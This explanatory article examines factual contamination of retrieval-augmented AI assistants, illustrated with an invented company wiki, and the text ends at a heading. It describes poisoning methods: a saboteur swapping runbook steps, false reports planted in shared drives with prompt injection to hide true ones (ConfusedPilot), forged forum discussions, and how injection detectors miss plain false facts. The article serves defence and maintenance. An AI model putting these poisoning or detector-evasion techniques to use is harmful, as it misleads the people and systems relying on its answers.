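# Factual contamination of retrieval corpora: how wrong statements in a document store become confident AI answers

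## What factual contamination is and how an error reaches an answer

A retrieval corpus is factually contaminated when it contains statements that are wrong for the questions a computer system will answer from them. The corpus is the collection of documents the system searches before it answers. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search finds passages in the corpus, software puts them into a language model's prompt, and the model answers from them. Many organisations use RAG to let staff query internal wikis, manuals and runbooks (written procedures that operators follow to run a system or restore it after a failure).

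Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGStress*, measured how much a model's accuracy depends on the documents it is given. They tested a small model (8 billion parameters) on multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. It answered 42.3% correctly with no documents and 98.6% with clean ones. When the documents gave a plausible wrong answer in the same authoritative tone, accuracy fell to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The test was harsh because each document came from a question in the same pool as the test questions, and in the corrupted runs the search could return only corrupted documents. A company wiki usually holds some correct pages too.

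Larkfield Logistics is an invented company with an invented wiki. Its engineers have an assistant that answers from the wiki and links to the page it used. Three statements on the wiki lead the assistant to give wrong answers.

The page on the order system gives the database version as 12. Larkfield retired version 12 in the spring and now runs version 16. An engineer about to install a driver asks which version the orders database runs, and the assistant answers 12.

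The payments page gives the service's endpoint, the network address where programs reach it, as host pay-test, port 8443. A heading far up the page makes clear that this address belongs to the test system; real payments go to a host called pay-live. When asked where the new checkout program should send customers' payments, the assistant answers pay-test, port 8443.

The runbook for an emergency shutdown of the warehouse system should tell operators to stop new orders, write the waiting orders to disk, and then cut power to the storage. Somebody with a grudge has swapped the last two steps. When an engineer asks the assistant for the procedure, it repeats the altered steps, which cut the power before the waiting orders are saved.

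All three answers include a working link, and an engineer who follows it finds the same statement on the page. Scrolling up to the heading would reveal the mistake only on the payments page.

### From the page to the answer

Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, describes the usual sequence, which begins before anyone asks a question. Software extracts the text of every page and cuts it into chunks, pieces of often a few hundred words that the system indexes and retrieves separately. At Larkfield, the cut falls between the heading "Test system" and the line with the address. The address was correct on the page, but its chunk lacks the heading, so it reads as the address for everyone.

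Chunk size matters in more than one way. According to the review of earlier work in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026), a large chunk may keep a false passage coherent, while small chunks may isolate the false claim and, if neighbouring chunks overlap, give the search several copies of it to find.

Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. A database stores the lists. When the engineer's question arrives, the same embedding model converts it too, and the search scores every chunk by its closeness to the question. A common score is the cosine similarity,

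sim(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖),

where q is the question's list and c the chunk's. The value approaches 1 as the two lists point in the same direction. There is no term in it for truth or for date. A page about database version 12 and a page about version 16 have almost the same subject, and either may come out ahead.

The system passes on only the k highest-ranked chunks, the top-k; Yang and colleagues used five. Some systems first run a reranker, a second model that reorders the candidates. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) treats reranking as a separate stage between search and answer. Software then puts the selected chunks into the prompt along with the question. In this plain form of RAG, as Weber points out, the language model takes no part in retrieval and only writes an answer from the material it receives. In agentic RAG, the model chooses the searches and may search again after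 reading the results, so a wrong passage in the first round can also misdirect the second.

How a model responds to a wrong chunk depends on whether it has other information that contradicts the chunk. A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between a retrieved passage and the model's own knowledge, or between two retrieved passages. In a conflict, the model may follow one side, report both, or abstain, which means refusing to answer because the evidence is missing or contradictory. The wrong shutdown procedure probably causes no conflict, because Larkfield's internal steps were never in any training data and the edit removed the correct order from the wiki.

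The resulting answer has perfect groundedness, which is the degree to which the retrieved passages support an answer, whether or not those passages are true. Weber lists users' ability to check an answer against its sources as an advantage of RAG. This check can show that a model departed from its sources, but not that the sources are wrong.

### Stale, out-of-scope and planted statements

Larkfield's database version is a stale statement: it was once correct but no longer applies. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) stress in *Stale-Document Poisoning* that the same evidence can be right at one date and wrong at another without a change of wording. They also stress that a document's date does not settle whether it still applies, since plenty of old guidance does. A validity boundary would settle this by stating explicitly when, or for which version, the guidance stops applying. In a real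 case, Amazon acknowledged in March 2026 that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

The line giving the payment endpoint is an out-of-scope statement, which is a true statement about a different version, system, place or time from the one the question concerns. Changing the address would be a mistake because the test team needs it. The fix is to add the words "test system" to the line itself.

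The swapped shutdown steps are a planted statement, meaning a false statement that somebody put into the corpus on purpose. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) formally defines this kind of attack as one in which an attacker adds documents to a knowledge base but doesn't change the search software or the model. Larkfield's saboteur instead edited an existing document, which is arguably worse because it also deleted the correct version that might have contradicted the false one.

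These categories do not cover every case. If a tired employee had swapped the steps by accident, the statement would be a plain mistake. Yang and colleagues list several other sources of such mistakes, including typing errors and faulty text recognition in scanned documents. The wording does not reveal the category, because the swapped steps look the same whether someone swapped them out of malice or fatigue. The difference matters to whoever has to find the cause and stop it from recurring.

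The experimental study of such errors is older than today's chat assistants. Pan, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation*, a paper whose first version dates from 2021, took about 2,000 Wikipedia passages and had both crowd workers and a text-generating model write false versions, each of which had to read fluently and contradict the original. They sorted the alterations into six types:

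- replacing an entity, such as a date or a stadium, with another of the same kind
- replacing a verb with its opposite, so that "force" becomes "prevent"
- adding a restriction, so that "every day" becomes "every day but Sunday"
- rephrasing a whole sentence to mean something contradictory
- disrupting an order, for instance by exchanging "former" and "latter" so that two things trade properties
- making several linked replacements that keep the false story coherent

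Two of Larkfield's errors look like entity replacements, although nobody replaced anything, and the swapped steps resemble the disrupted order. The list doesn't include missing restrictions, like the one that caused the trouble with the payment endpoint. A later protocol, *MIRAGE* (2026), comes closer because one of its families of altered passages keeps true statements but misleads, for example by leaving out a key constraint.

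Pan and colleagues mixed the false passages into a corpus of a million genuine ones. The crowd workers' versions made up only 0.2% of the corpus, but a keyword search placed a passage with a fabricated answer among the top five for almost 45% of the questions. The best of five question-answering models got 62.3% of questions exactly right before the false passages were added and 58.2% after. Its score fell to 29.5% when the false passages targeted the answers to the test questions. In a separate test of human readers, crowd workers scored 86.6% when the true passage came with three unrelated ones and 69.1% when it came with three false versions of itself. The models in this study copied short answers out of passages, and most of the questions were simple, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current assistant would perform. The six types are still a useful checklist for anyone building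 a test.

### Hallucination and prompt injection

Most users understand a hallucination as a statement that a model produces although no source contains it. Larkfield's "version 12" has a source, so it is not a hallucination in this sense, and a tool that compares answers with retrieved passages will not flag it. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a hallucination as an output with at least one claim that is false according to a stated reference and a stated rule for settling conflicts between sources. Under this definition, "version 12" is true if the reference is the wiki, but a hallucination if the reference is the running database. If the rule is that retrieved documents override the model's own knowledge, as in the paper's RAG example, a model that disregarded the page and correctly answered "version 16" would be hallucinating.

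Hallucinations can also become contamination. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) deals with agents (programs in which a language model works through many steps) that save facts to a memory and look them up later. If the model invents a graduation year and saves it, a later search returns that year as evidence. An assistant that drafts wiki pages can contaminate a company's documents in the same way.

Factual contamination differs from prompt injection, in which a retrieved passage contains orders to the model, for instance to disregard its earlier instructions or to send private data somewhere. A contaminated passage states something false in the same tone as any other page, so tools that look for orders find nothing in it. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, trained a small model to detect injected orders, and it caught 99.4% of them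 in test passages from the same generator as its training data. Rai then gave it 300 passages of plain false facts, which Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, had designed to be retrieved and repeated. The detector classified 298 as safe. Before its training, the model had flagged 14.3% of them, so learning to detect orders apparently made it worse at flagging false facts. Rai concludes that a system exposed to false facts needs a separate check for factual consistency.

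Runbooks are hard to classify because they consist of instructions. Rai's example is a sentence telling the reader to delete all previous output, which is harmless in a disk utility's manual and malicious in a news snippet. The detector classified both versions correctly in 75% of such pairs. Larkfield's swapped steps are written for a human operator and amount to a claim about the right procedure. If an agent with access to the power controls retrieves the runbook and carries it out, the same false claim becomes an instruction to a machine. This is still contamination, because nothing in the text diverts the model from the user's task, but a detector for injected instructions is no more likely to catch it.

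### The four-factor chain

A wrong page that no search ever returns harms nobody through the assistant. For an error to do damage on this route, four things must happen, and a product of probabilities keeps them apart:

P(harm) = P(error in corpus) × P(retrieved, given that) × P(adopted, given that) × P(acted on, given that)

Each "given that" takes in everything to its left. Suppose that Larkfield's assistant receives 10,000 questions a month. The values below are invented.

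| Factor | Meaning for a single question | Value | Questions remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in corpus | The wiki holds a statement that is wrong for this question | 0.04 | 400 |
| Retrieved | That statement is in one of the top-k chunks | 0.50 | 200 |
| Adopted | The answer presents the statement as true | 0.60 | 120 |
| Acted on | A person or an agent does what the answer implies | 0.25 | 30 |

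The product is 0.003, or 30 wrong actions a month. Halving any one factor halves the result, so it is worth comparing countermeasures at different stages.

The conditions on these factors are easy to overlook, and omitting them can make the estimate badly wrong. An analyst might find that the assistant repeats a wrong statement in 1.2% of all its answers (120 in 10,000) and enter 0.012 as the adoption factor. The product would then fall to 0.00006, or less than one wrong action a month, because the 1.2% already includes the rarity of errors and of their retrieval, and the multiplication counts both again. The conditions also matter in practice because each step depends on the one before it. A search can only return what the corpus contains, although the share of wrong documents is a poor guide to how often it returns them. In Pan and colleagues' study, wrong documents made up 0.2% of the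 corpus but were retrieved for almost half the questions. In one of Yang and colleagues' mixed corpora, 12 of every 13 documents were corrupted, and these supplied about 79% of the retrieved chunks. Adoption depends on which other chunks are retrieved with the wrong one, and whether an engineer acts depends on how the answer reads.

Researchers usually measure the third factor by the adoption rate, the share of test questions on which the model gives the wrong answer that the passage supports. Those who study deliberate poisoning call it the attack success rate. They put the false passage into the corpus themselves, so the first factor is 1 by design. If the system must then retrieve the passage, the rate combines retrieval with adoption, which Zou and colleagues treat as two separate necessary conditions. If the researchers give the passage directly to the model, the rate measures adoption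 alone.

Studies also differ in what they count as a wrong answer. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted one false passage for each of 100 questions. The false answer's wording appeared in 60 of the system's replies, but a second language model, acting as judge, classified only 35 as endorsing it and 9 as uncertain. A reply that quotes a false claim to reject it has not adopted the claim. Ahmed and colleagues count an error only where the model had answered correctly without the document. This isolates the damage done by retrieval, but it leaves out facts like Larkfield's shutdown order, for which the model had no correct answer without retrieval.

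The chain counts wrong actions but doesn't measure the harm they cause. An engineer who installs a driver for version 12 may see an error message and lose an hour. Cutting the power before the waiting orders are on disk loses the orders. The shutdown page can therefore deserve attention first, even if hardly anyone asks about it.

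## How wrong statements enter a document store, and how they are kept out

An organisation can lower the first factor in the chain, the chance that the corpus holds an error, without changing the search software or the model. The right remedy depends on how the errors get in. A page that nobody has edited for three years needs a different remedy from a forum thread that a program imported last night.

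### Pages that nobody updates

A page goes stale when somebody changes the thing it describes without updating the page. Larkfield's database administrator caused the "version 12" error by upgrading the database without opening the wiki. The only edit in the page's history is old and was correct at the time. Reviewers check edits, so they never see this page. Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022), in *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, note that documentation goes out of date silently, with no crash or error message to warn anyone.

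They measured this decay in the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share source code. Their program collected the names of functions, variables and other code elements from each project's wiki and README (its introductory page). It counted a name as outdated if it was in the source code when the page was last edited but had since disappeared from the code entirely. By this test, 3.9% of the names were outdated, and 19.2% of the documents and 28.9% of the projects had at least one outdated name. In Google's own projects, which are mostly smaller, 2.7% of the names were outdated and 5.4% of the projects had at least one. The share of names is probably the best guide to how often an assistant that answers one question at a time would encounter an outdated name.

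The outdated names in the popular projects had been wrong for 4.7 years on average. This overstates how long such errors usually last, because the average covers only errors still present on the day of the count, and long-lived errors are more likely to be among them. Of the outdated names that were fixed at some point in a project's history, about 45% were fixed within a month, although some counted as fixed only because somebody had deleted a source file and then restored it.

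The test also misses many errors. It can't catch Larkfield's "12", which is not the name of anything in the code, or a page that wrongly describes a function that still exists. *DocPrism* (2025) compared documentation with the code's behavior and found contradictions in 11% of developer-written pairs of code and documentation, which it treats as a conservative lower bound. In almost a third of the errors it found, the documentation described a feature that the code didn't have.

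AI coding agents may be adding to the problem. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn (2026), in *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined 29,669 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that such agents wrote between December 2024 and August 2025. In 63.2% of them, the agent changed code but no documentation file. Many of these changes may have needed none, and the study did not cover wikis kept outside the project or give a human figure for comparison. More worryingly, when an agent had changed a code file without touching documentation, a later change to that file came with a documentation update within 90 days in only 24% of cases, compared with 48% when the first change had included one. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) found that the instruction files programmers write for these agents had also gone stale in 23.0% of 356 projects. That figure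 is rough, because over a third of the hits in a hand-checked sample were false or doubtful.

### Values copied from another system or version

Suppose a Larkfield engineer writes a guide for new staff and pastes in the line with the payment address, but leaves out the heading that limits it to the test system. Anyone who writes pages can do this. A reviewer who tries the address gets a reply from a working server, and a search of the wiki finds the same address on the payments page. The page history shows only a new page by a competent author. The one useful clue is that the identical line appears in two places, and few reviewers would think to look for that.

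Later corrections to the original may not reach the copy. If Larkfield renames the test server, whoever corrects the payments page probably won't know that the guide exists and needs the same correction. Similarly, Yang and colleagues describe knowledge bases where staff keep adding documents and never remove the old ones, so several versions of a subject are stored together.

Sometimes the correct value is recorded outside the organisation. *READU* (Baek, Krampf and Pradel, 2026) gives the example of Spring Boot, a popular Java framework. Its documentation listed common login providers but omitted X (formerly Twitter), which a separate component, Spring Security, already supported. A reviewer could have read all of Spring Boot's own code without noticing the omission.

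### Edits by people with write access

Larkfield's saboteur needed only an ordinary wiki account. A wiki that keeps an edit history records the name and time of each edit, which helps trace the change once somebody suspects the page, although an edit made with a stolen password appears under a colleague's name. The edit looks like tidying because it only swaps two lines and changes no numbers or names. Only someone who knows why the storage must be powered off last would object.

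A saboteur who lacks permission to edit the correct page can still add a false document. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) studied Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant that answers from a company's shared files. In its scenario, a saleswoman with no part in planning saves a sales report with false figures to the shared drive, which already holds her manager's genuine report. When the sales director asked about sales, Copilot presented both reports and linked to both. The researchers counted this as a failed attack, because the director would see that one of the reports had to be wrong. To make the genuine report disappear from the answer, they had to add instructions addressed to the model, a technique called prompt injection. The false statement alone was fairly weak here, but only because the true one was still available, whereas the saboteur at Larkfield had overwritten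 the true statement.

The same researchers tested what happens when the person who planted a false report deletes it to hide the evidence. Copilot searched an index that it refreshed at intervals, so it kept answering from the deleted report for about 42 seconds, with a link that no longer worked. When the researchers removed the false text but kept the file, the delay was about 74 seconds. These timings are for one product in 2024. The delay depends on how often a system refreshes its index, and one that refreshes nightly could repeat a deleted statement for most of a day.

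### Material that arrives automatically

Many assistants also search text that no employee wrote, such as support tickets, forum threads and outside websites. Anyone who can post there can contaminate the corpus, though most who do are probably mistaken rather than malicious. A program fetches the text on a schedule, so no employee sees the edits.

Ask Astro is an open-source assistant for users of the data-processing tool Apache Airflow. When security engineers audited it in 2024, it indexed official manuals together with public bug reports, user-submitted code and threads from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, according to Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app*. It skipped Stack Overflow answers with a score of zero or less, but otherwise gave strangers' comments the same weight as the manuals.

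The auditors' most serious finding was that Ask Astro had no process for removing deleted sources from its index. An attacker could post a false discussion on the forum just before an import and delete it just after. The forum's moderators would find nothing, but the copy would stay in the index. Even without an attacker, advice that a user deleted after realising it was wrong would remain available to the assistant.

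Author names in the index were also unreliable. Ask Astro joined each bug report and its comments into a single text, and an outsider could write a comment that, once joined, looked like a separate discussion with official authors. A rule that favored the vendor's own staff would therefore have favored the forged discussion. The developers have since fixed this bug. Trail of Bits attributed the missing deletion process mainly to Ask Astro being a demonstration project, which is fair, but they also expected many other developers to start from its design.

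### AI answers that become pages

At Larkfield, an engineer asks the assistant which version the orders database runs. The assistant answers 12, based on an existing page, and the engineer pastes the number into a new migration guide. The next indexing run adds the guide to the search index. When a colleague asks the same question a month later, the search finds two pages that agree. They look like independent sources, although the guide's number came from the first page. Somebody then corrects the original page to 16, but the guide still lists 12 under a respected engineer's name, and nothing in it shows that the assistant supplied the number.

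RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe a malicious version of this loop. An employee unknowingly saves Copilot's false answer in his own document, the attacker deletes her original document, and later answers draw on the employee's copy. The researchers showed that they could chain two of their attacks, but they did not measure how often such copies arise in ordinary office work.

An AI rewrite of a document can lead to more wrong answers even if it adds nothing false. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, using articles from Wikinews, a sister site of Wikipedia. They had language models revise the articles and then gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model, multiple-choice questions about them. For articles from 2021, it got 86.3% right when it searched the originals and 79.7% when it searched revisions by Gemini 1.5 Flash. For the same articles, it got 89.0%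 right when it searched its own revisions, so the loss depends on which model does the rewriting.

Some of the loss could come from the search, because rewording a passage changes its embedding. To rule this out, the researchers also gave the model the whole article. Its score still fell from 96.0% with the originals to 88.1% with the Gemini 1.5 revisions. For example, one original article gave March 11, 2021 as the date the International Space Station released a pallet of old batteries. The revision gave only "March 2021", and the model picked March 8 from the options. With revisions by the newer Gemini 3, the score was 93.4%, which suggests that better models drop fewer details but still drop some.

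A reviewer who reads such a revision finds smooth prose and no false sentence. To notice the missing qualifier, the reviewer would have to compare the revision with the original line by line and know which details people will ask about. Editors, human or machine, cut qualifiers like "on the test system" to save space.

### Rules for upkeep

Assigning each page a named owner makes one person responsible for it. This takes little effort, but owners can only correct errors they hear about. If the database team upgrades the database without telling anyone, the owner of the orders page won't know to update it. Owners also change jobs, so someone has to reassign their pages. Imported forum threads have no owner inside the company unless the company appoints one for the whole import.

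An expiry date prompts someone to check a page even when nobody has reported a change. If Larkfield has 3,000 pages, each expires after six months, and a check takes ten minutes, the checks take 1,000 hours a year, more than half of one employee's working time. Larkfield would do better to keep short expiry periods for pages with version numbers, addresses and emergency steps. Removing an expired page from the index is sensible for the database page but dangerous for the shutdown runbook, which could become unavailable to the assistant during an emergency, so a warning on the page is safer there. A page can still become wrong between checks, because the database can change the day after one. Marking the page as valid "until the upgrade to version 13" closes this gap if the people who carry out the upgrade search for pages marked this way.

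With review before indexing, a second person must approve a page before the assistant may use it, even if the wiki publishes it immediately. This takes the reviewer's time and delays every change, including corrections. While the change from 12 to 16 waits for approval, the assistant keeps answering 12. Runbook edits should go to someone who has carried out the procedure, because a general editor would approve the swapped shutdown steps. For pages that an AI drafted, the reviewer should check each value against the running system, because checking it against the page that the assistant cited would repeat any error in that page. Review does not catch stale pages, because nobody submits them.

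Tighter write permissions reduce the number of people who could plant a false statement, but also the number who can fix one. An engineer who notices the "version 12" error but can't edit the page may leave it uncorrected. It makes sense to lock the runbooks and leave most of the wiki open. But locking a page achieves little if any employee can save a conflicting version in a folder that the assistant searches. The saleswoman in the Copilot study, for example, never touched her manager's report. The company therefore also has to limit which folders the index covers.

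Larkfield could also keep one authoritative record for each value. Its inventory system would hold the database version, and wiki pages would display the number from there instead of storing their own copies, so one update would correct every page. This takes engineering work, and it suits numbers and addresses much better than procedures. A mistake in the record would also appear on every page, leaving no conflicting page to reveal it.

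For imported text, Trail of Bits recommend that the index automatically copy every edit and deletion made at the source. They add that the organisation's own staff must still keep reviewing the index, because forum moderators have their own aims. They also want a record of where each text came from and what the reviewers did with it. Automatic deletion takes the least effort of these measures and would have fixed Ask Astro's worst weakness, but it does not remove a false thread that its author leaves online.

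### Automatic scans

These rules are supported mostly by reasoning, but there are measurements of how well automatic scans work. The scans have improved a good deal since the Ask Astro audit. They compare a page either with the system it describes or with other pages.

Tan, Wagner and Treude (2023), in *Wait, wasn't that code here before?*, turned their earlier search for outdated names into a tool that runs whenever a programmer submits a change. READU, from Baek and colleagues, looks for more than outdated names. One language-model agent looks for documentation that contradicts the project's code, a second checks facts outside the project, such as what a component from another supplier now supports, and a model then discards weak alerts. READU found 244 genuine documentation errors in 6,000 recent changes to six large projects, including the Linux kernel. Of its alerts, 75% were right,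 which implies about 80 false alarms. Checking a change cost less than one cent on average. At the time of writing, the projects' maintainers had confirmed 44 of the 66 errors reported to them.

Nobody knows how many errors READU missed, because there is no complete list to compare with. It also ignores old errors by design. In AutoGPT, one of the six projects, a README allowed version 16.10 of a program, but the project's settings required version 22. READU detected the mismatch, but its final check discarded the alert because the mismatch was older than the change under review. A company using such a tool would still have to fix its existing errors some other way.

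False alarms waste time, and *CASCADE* (2026) cites evidence that they also put even experienced developers off the tools that raise them. *CASCADE* accepts more missed errors in return for fewer false alarms. However, *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?* (2026) found that some of the apparent false alarms in its scoring had correctly flagged updates that developers had overlooked.

Comparing pages with each other is harder because the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of statements. A wiki with 10,000 statements contains almost 50 million pairs. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) calls it impractical to check all pairs even among the passages retrieved for one question. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues avoided checking every pair by using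 an agent called CLAIRE. It takes one fact at a time, searches the corpus for passages that might contradict it, reads them and searches again, for up to ten steps.

CLAIRE checked 700 randomly chosen facts from the English Wikipedia and flagged 44, of which human reviewers confirmed 23, or about 52%. From this the researchers estimate that at least 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts, plus or minus 1.7 percentage points, contradict something else in it. In a separate test on a collection with many more contradictions, CLAIRE was given random pairs of one contradicted fact and one sound fact. It scored the contradicted fact higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is too inaccurate for deleting pages automatically but good enough for suggesting where to look. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE than with their usual tools.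 All the experiments cost at most $4,000 in total.

CLAIRE might produce more false alarms on a company wiki than on Wikipedia, the only source Semnani and colleagues tested. It often confused things that share a name, and it sometimes flagged two statements that were true at different times. Larkfield's wiki has many cases of both. Its test and live payment addresses are both right, and so are a two-year-old report that mentions version 12 and a current page that mentions version 16. Models newer than GPT-4o, which the study used, may distinguish such cases more reliably, but no model can if the pages leave out the date or the system.

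Other programs look for contradictions only when a question comes in. *ConflictRAG* (2026) reports 90.8% accuracy at detecting conflicts among the retrieved passages. Checking only those passages takes less computation than searching the whole corpus, but errors on a page go unnoticed until someone asks about its subject. Neither kind of scan can find an error that no other page contradicts. Both would miss the swapped shutdown steps, and they would also miss "version 12" if the only other page on the subject were the guide that copied it.

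### How security catalogues classify the risk

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, covers contaminated document stores in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*, mainly under "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses". That entry includes data poisoning, which it says may be unintentional. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists "RAG Poisoning" as a technique. It has a separate entry, "False RAG Entry Injection", for text made to look like another document, as in Ask Astro's forged discussions. The US standards institute NIST, in its 2025 taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning*, discusses attacks through retrieved material under indirect prompt injection, a category that poorly fits false statements containing no instructions.

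ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy both assume an attacker. No attacker was behind the error on Larkfield's database page, or behind most of the outdated pages that Tan and colleagues counted. A company that took its controls only from these two catalogues would protect its wiki against sabotage but make nobody responsible for correcting errors like "version 12".

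## How retrieval selects the wrong page

Maintenance can't remove every error from a document store, so the second factor in the chain, the chance that the search returns a wrong statement among the top-k chunks, also matters.

### Ranking by subject

Larkfield's warehouse staff carry handheld scanners that run an in-house program called ShelfScan. The wiki has a reset guide for each of ShelfScan's three versions. Larkfield has retired version 2, a few sites still run version 3, and the rest run version 4. A supervisor asks how to reset a scanner. Suppose the question's embedding is q = (6, 3, 2). Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. As before, the search scores each page by the cosine similarity between q and the page's embedding c, (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖).

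The dot product q · c is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The length ‖q‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares, here √(36 + 9 + 4) = 7. For the version 2 guide, with the embedding (12, 4, 3), the dot product is 72 + 12 + 6 = 90 and the length is 13, so the similarity is 90 / (7 × 13), or about 0.989.

| Page | Embedding | q · c | ‖c‖ | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
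| Reset guide, version 2 (retired) | (12, 4, 3) | 90 | 13 | 0.989 |
| Reset guide, version 3 | (9, 6, 2) | 76 | 11 | 0.987 |
| Reset guide, version 4 (current) | (7, 4, 4) | 62 | 9 | 0.984 |
| Holiday policy | (2, 3, 6) | 33 | 7 | 0.673 |

The search separates the reset guides from the holiday policy by a wide margin, as designed, but it scores the retired guide only 0.005 above the current one. An incidental difference in wording can account for that gap. The version 2 guide might be a short page only about resetting, while the version 4 guide also explains a new charging dock, which moves its embedding slightly away from the question's. If k is 1, the model receives only the retired guide. If k is 3, it receives all three guides and has to choose between them. If the wiki held guides for ten retired versions, even a k of 5 might miss the current one.

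Some of these accidents are systematic. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that embedding-based search favors passages that are short, mention the subject early or repeat the question's words, sometimes over the passage that contains the evidence. Facts from an embedding model's training can also affect the ranking. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested eight models on passages that differed only in their answer. The models tended to rank a passage higher if it named an answer they scored as likely, even when the passage connected that answer to the question in the wrong way. If this carries over to company wikis, a page with a product's well-known default port could outrank the page with the unusual port the company actually uses.

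Naming a version in the question may help less than users expect, because embeddings represent numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 questions, such as who owns over 15% of a company. Each question came with two sentences that differed only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the models rated the right sentence as closer to the question in 54% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. With four-digit whole numbers, they did no better than guessing. This test is harder than a search for a version, because the model has to represent that 20 is more than 15, whereas a page about version 4 contains the same "4" as the question. Still, the result suggests that embeddings may handle version numbers poorly too, and direct tests with software manuals, described below, support this.

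### Facts cut off from their labels

The retired ShelfScan guide opens with a banner directing readers to the version 4 guide. The reset steps begin several paragraphs further down, so they end up in a different chunk. When the search returns that chunk, the model gets the steps without the banner, which a supervisor who opened the page would see at once.

*Beyond Top-K* (2026) measured this kind of loss in a long document whose tables give figures by fiscal year. With chunks of 800 characters, 67.4% of the chunks that contained numbers had no unit, so a reader could not tell, for example, thousands from millions. At 2,000 characters the share was 18.0%, and a program that took account of table structure when it split the text reduced it to 0.3%. But at every chunk size, about 28% of the chunks with numbers lacked any sign of their fiscal year, because the document stated the year once for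 a table that ran over many pages. These percentages describe a single document, but a retirement banner presents the same problem, because it appears once at the top of a page and applies to everything below it. No reasonable chunk size will include it every time.

The indexing software can repair the loss by copying the page's title, version and status into every chunk. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) tested a simple form of this on questions about research papers by adding the paper's title to each paragraph before computing its embedding. Answer scores rose with every model, by 0.10 to 0.13 for the four strongest. The models that wrote the answers did not receive the added titles, so the whole gain came from better search. An assistant for a wiki with outdated pages should also give the model these labels. Otherwise the retired guide might rank lower but would still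 look current whenever the search returned it.

Some labels help the search more than others. *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested search on the reports that companies file with the US securities regulator, which are long and repetitive, like the manuals for successive versions of a product. Leaving out the company and year made the right report harder to find, while leaving out section titles did little harm. Larkfield should keep its section titles anyway, because the heading "Test system" is the model's only indication of what the payment address is for. Labels can also outweigh the content. *A Systematic Framework for Enterprise Knowledge Retrieval* (2025) found that search improved when labels contributed 10% of a chunk's embedding and got steadily worse at higher shares.

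A method that takes more computation has a language model write a short introduction for every chunk. The AI company Anthropic reported in 2024 that this reduced search failures by 35–49%. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) objects that these figures come from an internal benchmark without peer review, and cites an independent evaluation that found only marginal gains. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) gives the general idea more support, reporting that building the surrounding text into each chunk's embedding improved search across whole collections for most ways of splitting the text. None of these results measures how often a search confuses an outdated page with a current one, but copying a version number into each chunk takes so little work that it hardly needs more evidence to justify it.

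### VersionRAG

*VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) tested the confusion between versions directly. In its example, a user asks for the stability level of the function assert.CallTracker in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Ordinary RAG returns similar chunks from the manuals for versions 14.21.3, 15.14.0 and 16.20.2. Only the 16.20.2 manual marks the function as deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it. The right chunk is among the results, but the others mislead the model.

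Their own system prepares the documents in five steps:

1. A language model reads the first pages of each document and extracts its title, version and type.
2. The model groups the different versions of the same document.
3. The software builds a graph, a network of linked records, that puts the versions in order.
4. It cuts the documents into chunks and stores each chunk's embedding together with its version number.
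5. It records what changed between versions. It takes the changes from published change logs where they exist, and otherwise compares consecutive versions line by line.

A language model classifies each question as a request for content, a list of versions or a change, and extracts any version number. If a content question names a version, the search ranks only the chunks from that version. For the other two kinds, the system looks in the graph or searches the recorded changes.

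The test set has 100 questions about 34 files, some 700 pages in all, from Node.js and two other software projects. Ordinary RAG passed the five most similar chunks to the model. The researchers also tested GraphRAG, a more general method that links the things a text mentions but does not record how one version follows another. With the largest of three language models, the systems answered these shares of the questions correctly:

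| Questions | Ordinary RAG | GraphRAG | VersionRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 58% | 64% | 90% |
| 20 about the content of a named version | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 about which versions exist | 35% | 80% | 100% |
| 10 about changes missing from any change log | 0% | 10% | 60% |

The 20 questions about a named version are the closest to an engineer's everyday use. Ordinary RAG got 11 of them right, although each question stated the version. GraphRAG did as well as VersionRAG on these questions, so the result is better evidence for tracking versions in some form than for VersionRAG in particular. Preparing the documents cost $0.17 with VersionRAG and $6.67 with GraphRAG.

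With the smallest language model, each of the three systems got only 40% of these 20 questions right. Huwiler and colleagues attribute small models' weak results partly to misread questions. The smallest model put 24% of all questions in the wrong category, compared with 8% for the largest. The system also needs a version number on a document's first pages. Manuals for published software usually have one, but wiki pages often don't.

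### Texts planted to be found

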